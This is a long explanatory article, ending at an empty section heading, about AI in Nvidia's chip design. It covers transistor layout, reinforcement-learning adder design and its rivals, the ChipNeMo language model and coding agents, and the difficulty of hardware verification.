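| Agents in ICLayout-Bench | Electrical performance and area | Not given | 3 to 180 nm | Limit of 1 to 12 hours per task |

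The table can't show which method is best, because the programs worked on different cells under different rules. Manufacturers keep the details of their processes confidential, so academic groups mostly use kits that imitate a modern process. SP&R and CPCell have each produced good results on such kits, but there are no published results for either on the libraries Nvidia used. CPCell's comparison of layout programs lists NVCell's process as "Unspecified". Lee and colleagues warn that even their layouts and the existing ones for the same academic library may not be fully comparable, because the netlists and cell architectures differ.

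The choice of test cells can also mislead. SO3-Cell failed to find the best order of connections within an hour for any of Song and colleagues' difficult 2-nanometre cells, which all had at least 16 transistors. But it laid out CPCell's 24-transistor flip-flop in 262 seconds when Cheng and colleagues limited the orders it could choose from.

The most interesting comparison would be between BonnCell and NVCell, since both have handled complete industrial libraries. Hougardy and colleagues have published 16 new test cells with up to 141 transistors, and a research kit they adapted to resemble industrial 2-nanometre rules. If Nvidia ran NVCell on these cells, the results would show how often it misses the narrowest layout and how much time it saves by not trying to prove that a layout is the narrowest.

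## How does AI design arithmetic circuits that people would not?

Once a cell library exists, engineers and their software combine its gates into larger circuits, such as adders. Nvidia's PrefixRL uses reinforcement learning (RL) for this. It changes an adder one piece at a time, measures the effect on area and delay, and learns which changes help. In Nvidia's best published comparison with a commercial tool, PrefixRL's 64-bit adder was 25% smaller at the same speed. Nvidia's H100 GPU contains nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits, though they probably take up less than a thousandth of the chip.

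### Why carries slow an adder

An adder can work the way people add on paper, column by column from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column overflows. For example, 11 + 6 is 1011 + 0110 in binary. With the columns numbered 0 to 3 from the right, column 1 contains 1 + 1, so it produces a carry. Columns 2 and 3 each contain a single 1, so the carry makes them overflow in turn, and the result is 10001, or 17.

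Engineers call a circuit that works this way a ripple-carry adder. It is small, but it is slow because column 3 can't finish until the carry has passed through the columns before it. In a 64-bit adder, a carry may have to pass through all 64 columns.

*Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (2025) gives 5n − 3 as the proven minimum number of gates for adding two n-bit numbers, or 317 gates for 64 bits. A ripple-carry adder can reach that minimum, so no design can use fewer gates. How little area a faster adder needs is still an open question.

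### Computing the carries in parallel

A prefix adder saves time by working out what each column would do with a carry before any carry arrives. Each column produces two signals from its input bits a and b:

g = a AND b (the column generates a carry by itself)

p = a XOR b (the column passes on a carry that it receives)

For 11 + 6, the signals are:

| Column | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
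| First number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Generate (g) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Propagate (p) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same two signals can describe a group of columns. A group generates a carry if its left part does, or if its right part does and the left part passes it on. It passes on an incoming carry only if both parts do:

G = G_left OR (P_left AND G_right)

P = P_left AND P_right

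In the example, columns 3 and 2 together have G = 0 and P = 1, while columns 1 and 0 have G = 1 and P = 0. Combining the two groups gives G = 0 OR (1 AND 1) = 1, so a carry leaves column 3. The circuit can compute both groups at once because neither depends on the other.

The carries come out the same however the designer groups neighbouring columns, as Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixAgent*, explain. A prefix graph records the chosen grouping, and each of its nodes combines two neighbouring groups. A four-bit adder always needs nodes for groups 1:0, 2:0 and 3:0, which supply the carries out of columns 1, 2 and 3. Other nodes are optional. Here are two possible graphs:

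| Group | Serial graph | Parallel graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | Column 1 with column 0 (step 1) | Column 1 with column 0 (step 1) |
| 3:2 | Not used | Column 3 with column 2 (step 1) |
| 2:0 | Column 2 with group 1:0 (step 2) | Column 2 with group 1:0 (step 2) |
| 3:0 | Column 3 with group 2:0 (step 3) | Group 3:2 with group 1:0 (step 2) |
| Total | 3 nodes, 3 steps | 4 nodes, 2 steps |

The parallel graph has one more node than the other graph but takes one fewer step. The computer scientist Marc Snir proved that, for n bits, the number of nodes plus the number of steps can't be less than 2n − 2. For four bits the limit is 6, and both graphs reach it.

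The differences are much larger at 64 bits. The serial graph has 63 nodes and takes 63 steps, while a regular design that Jack Sklansky published in 1960 has 192 nodes and takes six. But one node in Sklansky's design must drive 32 others, and gates slow down under heavy loads. Synthesis software can compensate with stronger gates or buffers, but these add area. The number of nodes and steps is therefore a poor guide to the size and speed of the finished circuit.

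### Learning to edit the graph

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) turns the design of a prefix graph into a game. The state is the current graph, which the program stores as a grid showing whether each possible node is present. Each action adds or removes one node. Dally's 2023 example adds node 3:2 to a four-bit graph, the node that distinguishes the parallel graph above from the serial one.

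After each action, the following happens:

1. The program repairs the graph if necessary. For example, node 3:1 may need to combine column 3 with group 2:1. If node 2:1 is missing, the program adds it, so every graph describes a working adder.
2. A circuit generator converts the graph into logic gates.
3. A synthesis tool improves the circuit by resizing gates, duplicating some and inserting buffers.
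4. The program measures the circuit's area and delay.
5. The agent receives the reduction in area and the reduction in delay as its rewards. An increase counts as a negative reward.

A 4-bit graph has only three optional nodes, so a program could try all eight combinations. A 64-bit graph has 1,953 optional nodes, which gives about 10^588 combinations.

The agent uses Q-learning, a method that became famous when researchers used it to train neural networks to play Atari games. Dally made the same comparison at GTC, saying that the program treats the adder as if it were "an Atari video game". For every node that the agent could add or remove, a neural network estimates a Q-value, the total reward the agent can expect if it makes that change now and chooses well afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards

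reward now + γ × Q-value of the best next change

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The long view is useful because a new node may only add area until later changes make use of it.

### From one score to a curve of designs

Area and delay usually pull in opposite directions, so the network estimates a separate Q-value for each. The agent then combines them using a weight w between 0 and 1:

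score = w × area value + (1 − w) × delay value

Suppose adding a node has an area value of −1 and a delay value of +2, after scaling to comparable units. If w is 0.5, the score is +0.5 and adding the node looks worthwhile. If w is 0.8, the score is −0.4 and the agent would do better to leave it out.

Roy and colleagues trained separate agents with different weights on size and speed and pooled their designs. The best designs form a curve called a Pareto frontier. For any design on the curve, no other design in the pool is smaller without being slower, or faster without being larger. An engineer can pick the smallest adder that is fast enough for a particular place on the chip.

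Designing circuits this way takes a great deal of computing. According to NVIDIA's July 2022 blog post *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, synthesis takes about 35 seconds for each 64-bit adder. The researchers used 256 CPUs for every GPU, let the agent continue while it waited for rewards, and stored the results in case the same graph came up again. Training for 64 bits still took over 32,000 GPU hours, or more than three and a half years on a single GPU. NVCell's overnight run on one GPU uses far less computing, although a chip can use the same adder design thousands of times.

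### Why an adder should barely meet its timing

At GTC, Dally said that PrefixRL aims for an adder that "barely meets timing and is as small and low power as ...", rather than the fastest one, according to PC Gamer. An adder on a chip usually has to finish before a tick of the clock, when flip-flops store its result, so a result that is ready early has to wait.

Speed that the chip can't use may be expensive. Song, Swope and colleagues (2024), in *CircuitVAE*, a later Nvidia project, designed 64-bit adders with three different weights on delay:

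| Weight on delay | Area (square micrometres) | Delay (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 449 | 0.465 |
| 0.66 | 572 | 0.360 |
| 0.95 | 860 | 0.333 |

Going from the second adder to the third cuts the delay by 7.5% but adds 50% to the area. If the clock allows 0.47 nanoseconds for the addition, the first adder is fast enough, and the third would take up nearly twice the space for no benefit.

Timing also helps explain why the designs look strange. An adder inside a larger circuit may receive some bits later than others. A good design can save area by using slow serial chains where bits arrive early, then use that area for parallel shortcuts where they arrive late. Textbook adders follow a regular pattern regardless of when bits arrive. NVIDIA reports that PrefixRL's best graphs are irregular, and Dally called them "totally bizarre designs that no human would ever come up with".

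A person would be unlikely to draw such a graph by hand, but computers could produce adders tailored to their inputs long before PrefixRL. One method that Zuo and colleagues used for comparison, from 2007, minimises area when bits arrive at different times. It uses dynamic programming, a conventional technique that solves a large problem by combining solutions to smaller ones.

### What is 20 or 30% better?

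Dally said the designs were "20 or 30% better than the human designs", but not on which measure. Nvidia has published several results that he could have meant:

| Result for 64-bit adders | Compared with | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| PrefixRL paper | Existing designs and search methods | Up to 30.2% less area at equal delay |
| 2022 blog post | Adder from a commercial design tool | 25% less area at equal delay |
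| Dally's 2023 slides | Apparently a commercial tool's adder | Delay cut from 550 to 320 picoseconds at equal area |

*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* links his remark to the 25% result, which seems right. If so, "better" means smaller at the same speed, and the "human design" is an adder from a commercial program. Dally's slides show a 42% reduction in delay, so the advantage depends heavily on whether area or delay is held fixed.

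The 25% and 30.2% are also the largest gains Nvidia found, not averages. For 32-bit adders, the largest gain in the paper was 16.0%. Neither result measures power directly. Roy and colleagues optimised only area and delay, though Nvidia says power closely follows area in these circuits.

The paper includes a good test of whether the designs work outside the agent's training conditions. Roy and colleagues trained the agent with open-source software and a 45-nanometre cell library, then rebuilt its adders with a commercial tool and an 8-nanometre library. The adders were still smaller and faster than the commercial tool's own.

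Zuo and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) found a much smaller advantage over a commercial tool. Adders from their program, PrefixAgent, were 3 to 6% smaller than the tool's in a 32-nanometre process, at almost the same delay. A weak method probably doesn't explain the smaller advantage, because in a separate test PrefixAgent produced smaller adders than the group's own reconstruction of PrefixRL at every size from 16 to 64 bits. Commercial tools may have improved since 2022. The timing requirements also differed, and Nvidia reported the best point on a whole curve. Whatever the reason, 25% is not a safe estimate of how much smaller a typical adder would be.

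### Do the strange designs depend on reinforcement learning?

Nvidia researchers, including several of PrefixRL's creators, soon found a better method than RL. CircuitVAE uses one neural network to turn each graph into a list of numbers and another to turn such lists back into graphs. A third network predicts a circuit's cost from its list. Nodes in a graph can only be added or removed, but the program can adjust the numbers gradually to lower the predicted cost. The predictions are reliable only near designs in the training data, so the program penalises lists that are too far from those designs. It then synthesises the most promising designs and trains the networks on the results.

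Song, Swope and colleagues allowed each method up to 70,000 simulations of 64-bit adders. With a weight of 0.66 on delay, the best adders were:

| Method | Area (square micrometres) | Delay (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitVAE | 572 | 0.360 |
| Genetic algorithm | 598 | 0.363 |
| PrefixRL | 650 | 0.368 |

CircuitVAE matched PrefixRL's best result with a little over a third of the simulations. A plain genetic algorithm, the kind of search NVCell uses for wiring, also beat PrefixRL at all three weights. PrefixRL might do better with more simulations, since its original 64-bit training took over 500,000 steps. But RL is not the only way to find unusual adders, and it may not be a very efficient one.

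CircuitVAE was also tested under more realistic conditions than most of its rivals. The researchers used it to design 31-bit adders for a real Nvidia circuit, with an 8-nanometre library and the actual arrival times of the bits. Its adders beat both the commercial tool's designs and common human ones.

More recent methods borrow from language models and image generators. For *PrefixGPT*, Ding, Ning and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to write an adder as a sequence of grid coordinates, and a filter blocks any choice that would make the graph invalid. *AC-Refiner* (2025) proposes both adders and multipliers using diffusion models, which many image generators also use. It synthesises the promising designs and uses the best for further training.

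PrefixAgent uses a language model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, to design the circuit. An earlier program, PrefixLLM, used a language model to write out the whole graph, but when Zuo and colleagues tried it, it kept producing ripple-carry adders or copying the graph it started from. PrefixAgent makes the task easier by having the model first arrange only the nodes that compute the final carry, while ordinary software fills in the rest. The model then reads timing measurements and calls tools that shorten slow paths or reduce the load on busy nodes.

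To get examples of good changes for training the model, the researchers used software that can compactly represent every possible grouping of the columns. They picked out good designs and worked out the steps that turn a serial adder into each one. They trained the model on most of the resulting 815 sequences, which took about 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

They then compared six methods on 64-bit adders with delays of about 1.5 nanoseconds. In one test, the right half of the bits arrived early, and in the other the arrival times were random:

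| Method | Area with right half early (square micrometres) | Area with random arrival (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 1,130 | 1,134 |
| PrefixRL | 1,078 | 1,104 |
| CircuitVAE | 1,074 | 1,097 |
| PrefixGPT | 1,051 | 1,094 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1,045 | 1,075 |
| PrefixAgent | 938 | 953 |

PrefixRL's adders were only 3 to 5% smaller than those from dynamic programming, which involves no learning. The comparison is probably unfair to PrefixRL and CircuitVAE, because Zuo and colleagues rebuilt both programs and allowed each only 5,000 samples per test. PrefixAgent's lead is still impressive, and it ran more than ten times as fast as the search methods because it needs no new training for each adder. Without special training, the same language model and tools produced a 1,106-square-micrometre adder in the first test, close to PrefixRL's result.

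### How much does a better adder help a chip?

Nvidia introduced the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, in 2022. TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 GPU has nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits* quotes Rajarshi Roy, the lead author of the PrefixRL paper, who wrote that the chips have "nearly 13,000 AI designed circuits". The blog post that Roy co-wrote calls them "instances", meaning copies, so the number of different designs could be far smaller. Nvidia has not published that number.

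The 13,000 circuits take up very little of the H100's area. One of the 64-bit adders in the blog post measures 31.4 square micrometres. If all the circuits were that size, they would cover about 0.4 of the chip's 814 square millimetres, or 0.05%. If each were 25% smaller than the alternative, they would save about 0.14 square millimetres in total. The actual circuits vary in size and not all of them are adders, but even if they averaged ten times this size, they would cover only 0.5% of the chip.

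A better adder matters more in a circuit that the chip repeats many times. An AI chip mainly does multiplication, and every multiplier contains an adder. As *AC-Refiner* explains, a multiplier first multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, which gives 64 products for two 8-bit numbers. A network of small adders then reduces these to two rows, and a carry-propagate adder, which can be a prefix adder, sums the rows. Because this last adder is only one of the multiplier's three parts, improving it can't shrink the whole multiplier by the same percentage.

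Zuo and colleagues tested PrefixAgent's adder designs in a grid of 256 units that multiply and add, a common arrangement in AI chips. They replaced two adders in each unit. With commercial tools, the grid became 2.4% smaller for 8-bit numbers and 1.6% smaller for 16-bit numbers, and its delay fell by less than 1%.

Using shorter number formats has helped far more. In his Singapore talk, Dally said that Nvidia's move from 32-bit to 4-bit formats had made its GPUs 32 times as fast over 12 years, mainly because the resources needed for multiplication grow with the square of the number of bits (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*).

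AI can also redesign more of the circuit at once. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had improved the arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. One multiplier became about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two, and one adder became about 15% smaller with no change in speed, according to the Chinese news report *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI estimates that the changes together cut the cell area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by about 10%, and says that tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

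These savings are several times larger than those Zuo and colleagues achieved by replacing adders alone. OpenAI's models also changed the multiplication circuits, the conversion between number formats and the division of work between clock cycles. But the savings are measured against earlier versions of OpenAI's first chip, which may have left more room for improvement than a mature design. OpenAI's work with Nvidia's competitor AMD is a harder test, because the models rewrote the RTL code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU that engineers had already optimised heavily. The models improved a combined measure of the blocks' power, performance and area by up to 14%, and AMD has included some of the changes in a chip design it recently sent for manufacture.

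## How do Nvidia's language models help engineers and handle bugs?

ChipNeMo, a language model Nvidia trained on its own design files, can answer engineers' questions, write scripts for design tools and summarise bug reports. In Nvidia's published tests, it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at answering questions and writing scripts, but GPT-4 was better at handling bugs. Nvidia has published almost nothing about BugNeMo, the other model Dally named. Since 2025, Nvidia's engineers have widely used general coding agents from other companies. On public tests of hardware code, general models now do at least as well as specially trained ones.

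### Why designers need someone to ask

Several engineering teams work for up to two years on a chip like the H100, according to *Silicon Volley*, NVIDIA's 2023 blog post announcing its ChipNeMo language model. No single engineer knows the whole design. The paper *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) cites internal studies in which debugging and checklist tasks took up to 60% of a typical designer's time. Engineers often have to wait for answers because the expert on a particular block or tool may work on another continent.

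A general chatbot can explain what a flip-flop does, but not what a particular buffer in an Nvidia GPU is for or which command runs Nvidia's in-house test generator. In 2023, using an outside model also meant sending confidential design data to another company.

Early on, Dally said that improving designers' productivity by even a couple of percent would justify the work on the model, though Nvidia hoped for more (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ChipNeMo LLM Will Help Design Chips*). If debugging and checklists take 60% of designers' time, cutting that work by one-thirtieth would save 2% of their total time.

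### Training a general model on company files

Nvidia built ChipNeMo in several sizes, so published accounts of it differ. Dally's slides from August 2023 show a model with 43 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), based on Nvidia's own NeMo model. The first version of the paper describes models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, based on Meta's Llama 2, and a later version adds one with 70 billion.

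Liu and colleagues first continued the model's pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a text. They collected 23.1 billion tokens of RTL, specifications, test code, bug reports and other internal files, and added some public text from Wikipedia and GitHub to help the model keep its general knowledge. They cut design code from 47% of the collected data to 24.5% of the training mix and raised documentation from 18% to 34%, because documentation explains what the code is for.

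This training took only about 1.5% as much computing as the original pretraining, but it had to change the model's parameters in small steps. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.4% on chip design questions without any extra training. Its score rose to 49.8% after training with small steps but fell to 25.5% when the researchers used much larger ones.

On multiple-choice questions about Nvidia's own designs, the 13-billion-parameter ChipNeMo scored 67.9%, while Llama 2 scored 43.6% at the same size and 52.3% with 70 billion parameters. Results like this are the basis for Nvidia's claim that a specially trained model can replace one five times as large. The claim holds for knowledge that was missing from the larger model's training data.

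A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ChipNeMo on examples of instructions and good responses. The first version used 128,000 general examples and about 1,150 from Nvidia's experts. This fine-tuning came after the continued pretraining, and the order mattered. When the researchers started instead from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had already tuned for chat, the continued pretraining made it useless for the later tasks.

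The last part is retrieval. When an engineer asks a question, a search model finds relevant passages in Nvidia's documents and adds them to the question, so ChipNeMo doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. For example, one engineer asked what a certain buffer was for. The search model found a passage explaining that the memory system can return data in a different order from the requests, and that the buffer puts it back in order.

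Liu and colleagues trained the search model on questions that another language model had written about randomly chosen passages. They paired each question with the passage that answered it and with similar passages that did not. This training raised the share of searches that found the right passage by 30% compared with a standard search model.

### How ChipNeMo compared with GPT-4

Nvidia's engineers rated the answers and bug summaries on a seven-point scale. For easy scripts, a program checked whether at least one of five attempts was correct. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter ChipNeMo after fine-tuning on both general and Nvidia examples:

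| Test | Llama 2 70B chat | GPT-4 | ChipNeMo 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from memory | 1.81 | 2.84 | 4.80 |
| Questions, with retrieved documents | 3.86 | 4.52 | 5.26 |
| Easy scripts for a private Python tool | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Easy scripts for a commercial timing tool | 7% | 20% | 45% |
| Technical summary of a bug | 4.35 | 6.30 | 5.05 |
| Summary of a bug for managers | 4.95 | 6.25 | 5.25 |
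| Recommending who should handle a bug | 5.00 | 6.00 | 4.27 |

ChipNeMo's lead over GPT-4 in answering questions shrank from 1.96 points to 0.74 when both models had access to the documents. GPT-4 with the documents scored almost as well as ChipNeMo without them, so giving a strong general model the relevant documents achieved most of what training on billions of tokens of company text did.

The script results are less fair to GPT-4, which could hardly have known the commands of a private Nvidia tool. Liu and colleagues report no result for GPT-4 with the tool's documentation. ChipNeMo improved from 49% to 77% on the easy Python scripts when it received descriptions of the relevant commands. But on hard tasks from real projects, which engineers marked out of ten, the extra text lowered its score from 3.6 to 2.3. Even a score of 3.6 means that engineers still had a lot to correct.

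GPT-4 scored highest on all three bug tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that summarising needs less specialist knowledge than the other jobs. This seems right, since most of what the model needs is already in the bug report. This version of ChipNeMo was worse than ordinary Llama 2 at recommending an assignee. A version trained without Nvidia's instruction examples did better, scoring 5.45, so the examples may have lowered the score, though the test had only 30 bugs.

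### One bug report, from summary to assignment

Liu and colleagues published a disguised report from Nvidia's bug database, which also holds requests for new features and other tasks. Report 002 is a request for measurements of the power used by a finished chip's "fabrics", so engineers can compare it with the estimates they made before manufacture. Fabrics generally carry data between the blocks of a chip. The request covers five levels of activity and two voltages, and its writer adds that separate figures for each of the chip's six modules "will help".

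In the comments, User A asks whether future chips will need the same measurements, and User B expects they will. User A then asks for specific needs, timelines and a priority, and the discussion ends there.

The system processes a report like this in several steps:

1. It replaces long file paths with short names, because reports often contain large pieces of log files.
2. If the text is still too long for the model, it divides the text into chunks, and the model summarises each one.
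3. The model combines the summaries, repeating the process until everything fits into a single request.
4. It writes one summary for engineers and another for managers.
5. It recommends who should act next.

The technical summary for report 002 lists the activity levels and voltages correctly, but it presents the requester's wish for separate figures as a requirement (the data "needs to be broken down per module"). An engineer who read only the summary might spend time on measurements that the requester could have done without.

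The summary for managers retells the conversation and ends with User A's unanswered question. The model recommends User B, which is sensible because User B has to answer before anyone can start. The choice is also easy, since the comments name only two people. Choosing among thousands of engineers not mentioned in the report would be much harder.

The system does not identify a likely cause. Report 002 has none because it is a request, but Liu and colleagues also left diagnosing failures from logs to later research. In *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether general models could diagnose 34 faulty designs whose problems appeared during synthesis or simulation. OpenAI's o3-mini explained the cause correctly at least once in five attempts for all 34, and most other recent models did so for over 80%. An engineer given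 five explanations would still have to work out which is right.

### What is public about BugNeMo?

BugNeMo's name suggests that it specialises in bug reports. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes ChipNeMo and BugNeMo together as Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. However, those figures match the first version of the ChipNeMo paper, which came out more than two years before Dally's remark. Nvidia does not appear to have published BugNeMo's size, training data or accuracy.

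It isn't clear which model does what. In Computer Weekly's account of the GTC conversation, ChipNeMo summarises bug reports and automatically routes them to the right designers, whereas the system in the paper only recommends a person. Nvidia hasn't said how often the routing is correct, or whether a manager checks it.

Research on ordinary software suggests how such routing could work. A company's bug database holds thousands of old reports and records who handled each one, so a model can learn to predict from a report's text who should handle it. *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model this way and restricting its output to a list of real developers so that it can't invent a name. Microsoft has used language models to assign faults in its cloud services, according to *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking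 in the Generative AI Era* (2025).

Nvidia has plenty of material for this, since ChipNeMo's training data included 2.4 billion tokens of bug reports. But old assignments become misleading when people change jobs, so the model would also need a current record of who works on what.

### Asking the model instead of a colleague

At GTC, Dally's main argument for ChipNeMo was that it can act as a mentor. Junior designers can ask it how a part of the GPU works, so senior designers don't have to keep explaining the basics. This could help both groups, but junior designers are also the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

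One of ChipNeMo's sample answers in Liu and colleagues' paper gives the wrong reason for adding retiming stages, which is that they reduce the time signals take to travel between different parts of the chip. A retiming stage is a set of flip-flops partway along a long connection, dividing it into sections that a signal can cross in one clock tick. This lets the clock run faster, but the signal usually takes longer to arrive because it has to wait for a tick at each set of flip-flops. The rest of the answer is mostly reasonable, so a beginner could easily accept the mistake.

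The published ratings give only a rough idea of the risk, because they are averages and don't show how many answers were badly wrong. ChipNeMo's answers averaged 5.58 out of 7 when the search model found the right passage and 4.39 when it didn't. Nvidia has not published an error rate for ChipNeMo in daily use or a measurement of how much time it saves senior designers.

### What Nvidia's engineers use now

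Shvartsman's *When Nvidia's CEO Says 100% of Engineers Use Cursor, He's Not Exaggerating* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in October 2025 that "100% of our software engineers and chip designers use Cursor", a code editor with a built-in AI agent. His mention of chip designers matters because most other accounts cover Nvidia's developers in general.

Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, reports that more than 30,000 Nvidia developers use the editor every day and commit three times as much code as before. One Nvidia team has automated much of its bug fixing. An agent collects information from the bug ticket and the documentation, changes the code and tests the result. Wei Luo, an Nvidia vice president, said that Nvidia had previously used coding tools from other suppliers and some of its own, but that development sped up significantly only after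 it adopted Cursor.

These figures come from a supplier's advertisement, so they should be read with some caution. More code does not necessarily mean more finished work. Cursor also reports that bug rates "have stayed flat", but if this means bugs per line, three times as much code would contain three times as many bugs. Cursor says new employees become productive faster, the benefit Dally hoped for from ChipNeMo, but gives no number.

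Nvidia has also adopted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nvidia announced in April 2026 that over 10,000 employees were using it with the GPT-5.5 model, and by May 40,000 had access, according to OpenAI's *How NVIDIA engineers and researchers build with Codex* (2026). OpenAI calls it the engineers' default tool for complex work. Nvidia wrote that "debugging cycles that once stretched across days are closing in hours", but the detailed examples in OpenAI's account involve software and machine learning experiments rather than RTL.

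Nvidia can now use an outside model without the risk that worried it in 2023. TweakTown reports that OpenAI keeps none of the data under the arrangement. Each agent runs on its own virtual machine and can read company data but can't directly change or delete it. This access lets a general agent look up internal documents much as ChipNeMo's search model did.

### Have general models overtaken specialised ones?

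Nvidia's researchers have published the best recent evidence, using a test called Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP). It has 783 human-written problems on designing and checking hardware. Verilog is a common language for writing RTL.

In *ACE-RTL*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1.7 million examples of hardware code. Language models had generated these examples from about 157,000 real RTL files, for instance by removing a feature or inserting a bug for the new model to fix. Training took about 10,000 GPU hours. The researchers then combined the model with Claude 4 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic. The trained model writes the code, a simulator tests it, and Claude examines the failures and suggests changes.

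In one case, the trained model had to design a circuit that detects irregularities in a clock signal. Its designs repeatedly checked for irregularities before measuring a normal interval for comparison. Claude detected the lack of progress and restarted the model with a warning about this mistake. After two restarts, the design waited for a full interval and passed.

Four months later, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, tried the general model GPT-5.3 without special training. Their system, HORIZON, lets an agent edit the code, run the tests and try again until everything passes. It saves each successful version and a record of each failure. These are the percentages of problems solved in the four kinds of task that both papers cover:

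| Task | Claude 4 Sonnet, single attempt | Nvidia's trained model, single attempt | Trained model and Claude, repeated attempts | GPT-5.3, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 37.9% | 39.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Writing code from a specification | 49.5% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Modifying code | 42.9% | 65.1% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Fixing bugs | 51.4% | 56.0% | 91.4% | 100% |

Special training helped a lot with modifying code but made little difference to the other tasks. Repeated attempts with feedback helped far more. In bug fixing, GPT-5.3 solved 25.7% of the problems in the first round and took 13 rounds to solve them all.

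The last two columns don't isolate the effect of training, because GPT-5.3 is newer than Claude 4 Sonnet and the limits on attempts differed. GPT-5.3 had up to 82 rounds on the hardest set of tasks, while Deng and colleagues ran five parallel attempts of up to 30 rounds each. In their comparison, the trained model worked better in the loop than Claude 4 did alone. But anyone choosing a system in 2026 could get a perfect score on these tasks without training a model.

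Real bugs are harder to fix than those in the evaluations, where both systems received feedback from the same tests that determined their scores. An engineer with a new bug report often has no test that reveals the fault, and writing one is part of verification. Yu and colleagues say their results do not mean AI has solved hardware design.

Some researchers still see a need for specialised models. *ChipLingo* (2026) argues that knowledge of chip design is spread across documents, tool commands and engineers' experience, and that general models need extra training to handle it adequately. But a model can neither train on nor look up experience that nobody has written down. For knowledge that is written down, the argument for extra training depends partly on older evidence, including tests in which ChipNeMo beat GPT-4.

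General models have probably overtaken specialised ones at writing and repairing hardware code when good tests are available. It is less certain that they are better at answering questions about Nvidia's private designs. Dally still spoke of ChipNeMo as a working tool in March 2026, and Nvidia has not published a comparison between it and a current general model with access to the same documents.

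## Can AI shorten verification, the longest stage?

Verification takes up about half of a typical chip project, and AI does a growing part of it. Agents can write tests, turn specifications into statements that software can prove, and trace failures to their causes, but they don't yet do the whole job reliably. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 95 designs to verify. The best agent wrote test code that compiled for every design but met all the requirements for only 20.

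### Why verification takes so long

Even a small circuit can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. Unlike an adder, most blocks have memory, so their output also depends on what happened earlier. A bug may appear only when, for example, a queue is full and two requests arrive on the same clock tick.

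*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification accounts for 60 to 70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. It also cites a 2024 industry survey in which the average team had over 14 verification engineers and about 12 design engineers at its peak. The design engineers also spent about half their time on verification, so verification took up the equivalent of roughly 20 of the 26 engineers.

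A newer survey of 604 engineers, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, puts verification's share lower, at roughly half of project time. Only 5% of the respondents working on custom chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024, and most needed several rounds of manufacturing. Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, does not blame any single cause. Logic errors are still a major reason for repeat manufacturing, but respondents also reported problems with firmware, power and timing.

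### Three ways to check a design

Simulation is the most common method. Engineers build a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the design and compares its outputs with the expected ones, which often come from a separate reference model. They write some tests by hand and let software generate others at random within set limits. They also measure coverage, such as the share of RTL lines that the tests have run. Even with high coverage, simulation misses a bug if no test triggers it, or if a test does but the testbench checks the wrong thing.

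Formal verification proves properties of a design, for example that a queue never accepts an item when it is full. A program called a model checker searches the states that the design can reach, then either proves the property or produces a sequence of inputs that violates it. For the adder, a formal tool can prove that it matches a simple reference design for all 2^128 input pairs. But a proof covers only the stated property. Each extra bit of memory can also double the number of states, so on a large block the search may end without an answer.

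Emulation runs the design on special hardware that engineers configure to behave like the circuit. It is much faster than simulation, so they can run large pieces of real software before the chip exists. But it tests the design only with the software they choose to run, and faults are often harder to trace because fewer internal signals are visible. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia still has to emulate its designs because AI can't take over all of verification.

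Nvidia's thousands of engineers use billions of hours of computing a year to run millions of tests, according to the EDA company Cadence. One billion hours would keep about 114,000 processors running all year.

### What Dally wants to shorten

Long before a new GPU is ready to manufacture, Nvidia has what Dally called "the F model", which is "basically an executable model of the GPU". Engineers can run programs on such a model and compare the results with those of the RTL. In PC Gamer's transcription, Dally said Nvidia would like to "collapse that space", apparently meaning the time between having the model and tape-out. He called verification the "real long pole", the task that determines how long that period lasts.

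Dally said Nvidia was looking at using AI "to prove the designs work more quickly". He may have meant formal proof, or just gaining enough confidence to manufacture the chip. Unlike with NVCell, he gave no figure for time saved.

Verification is also harder to automate than cell layout. NVCell can test each layout with a program that detects every violation of a fixed set of rules. No program can do the same for a GPU's behaviour, because someone first has to work out what the designers intended and express it as tests or properties.

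### A property that proves too little

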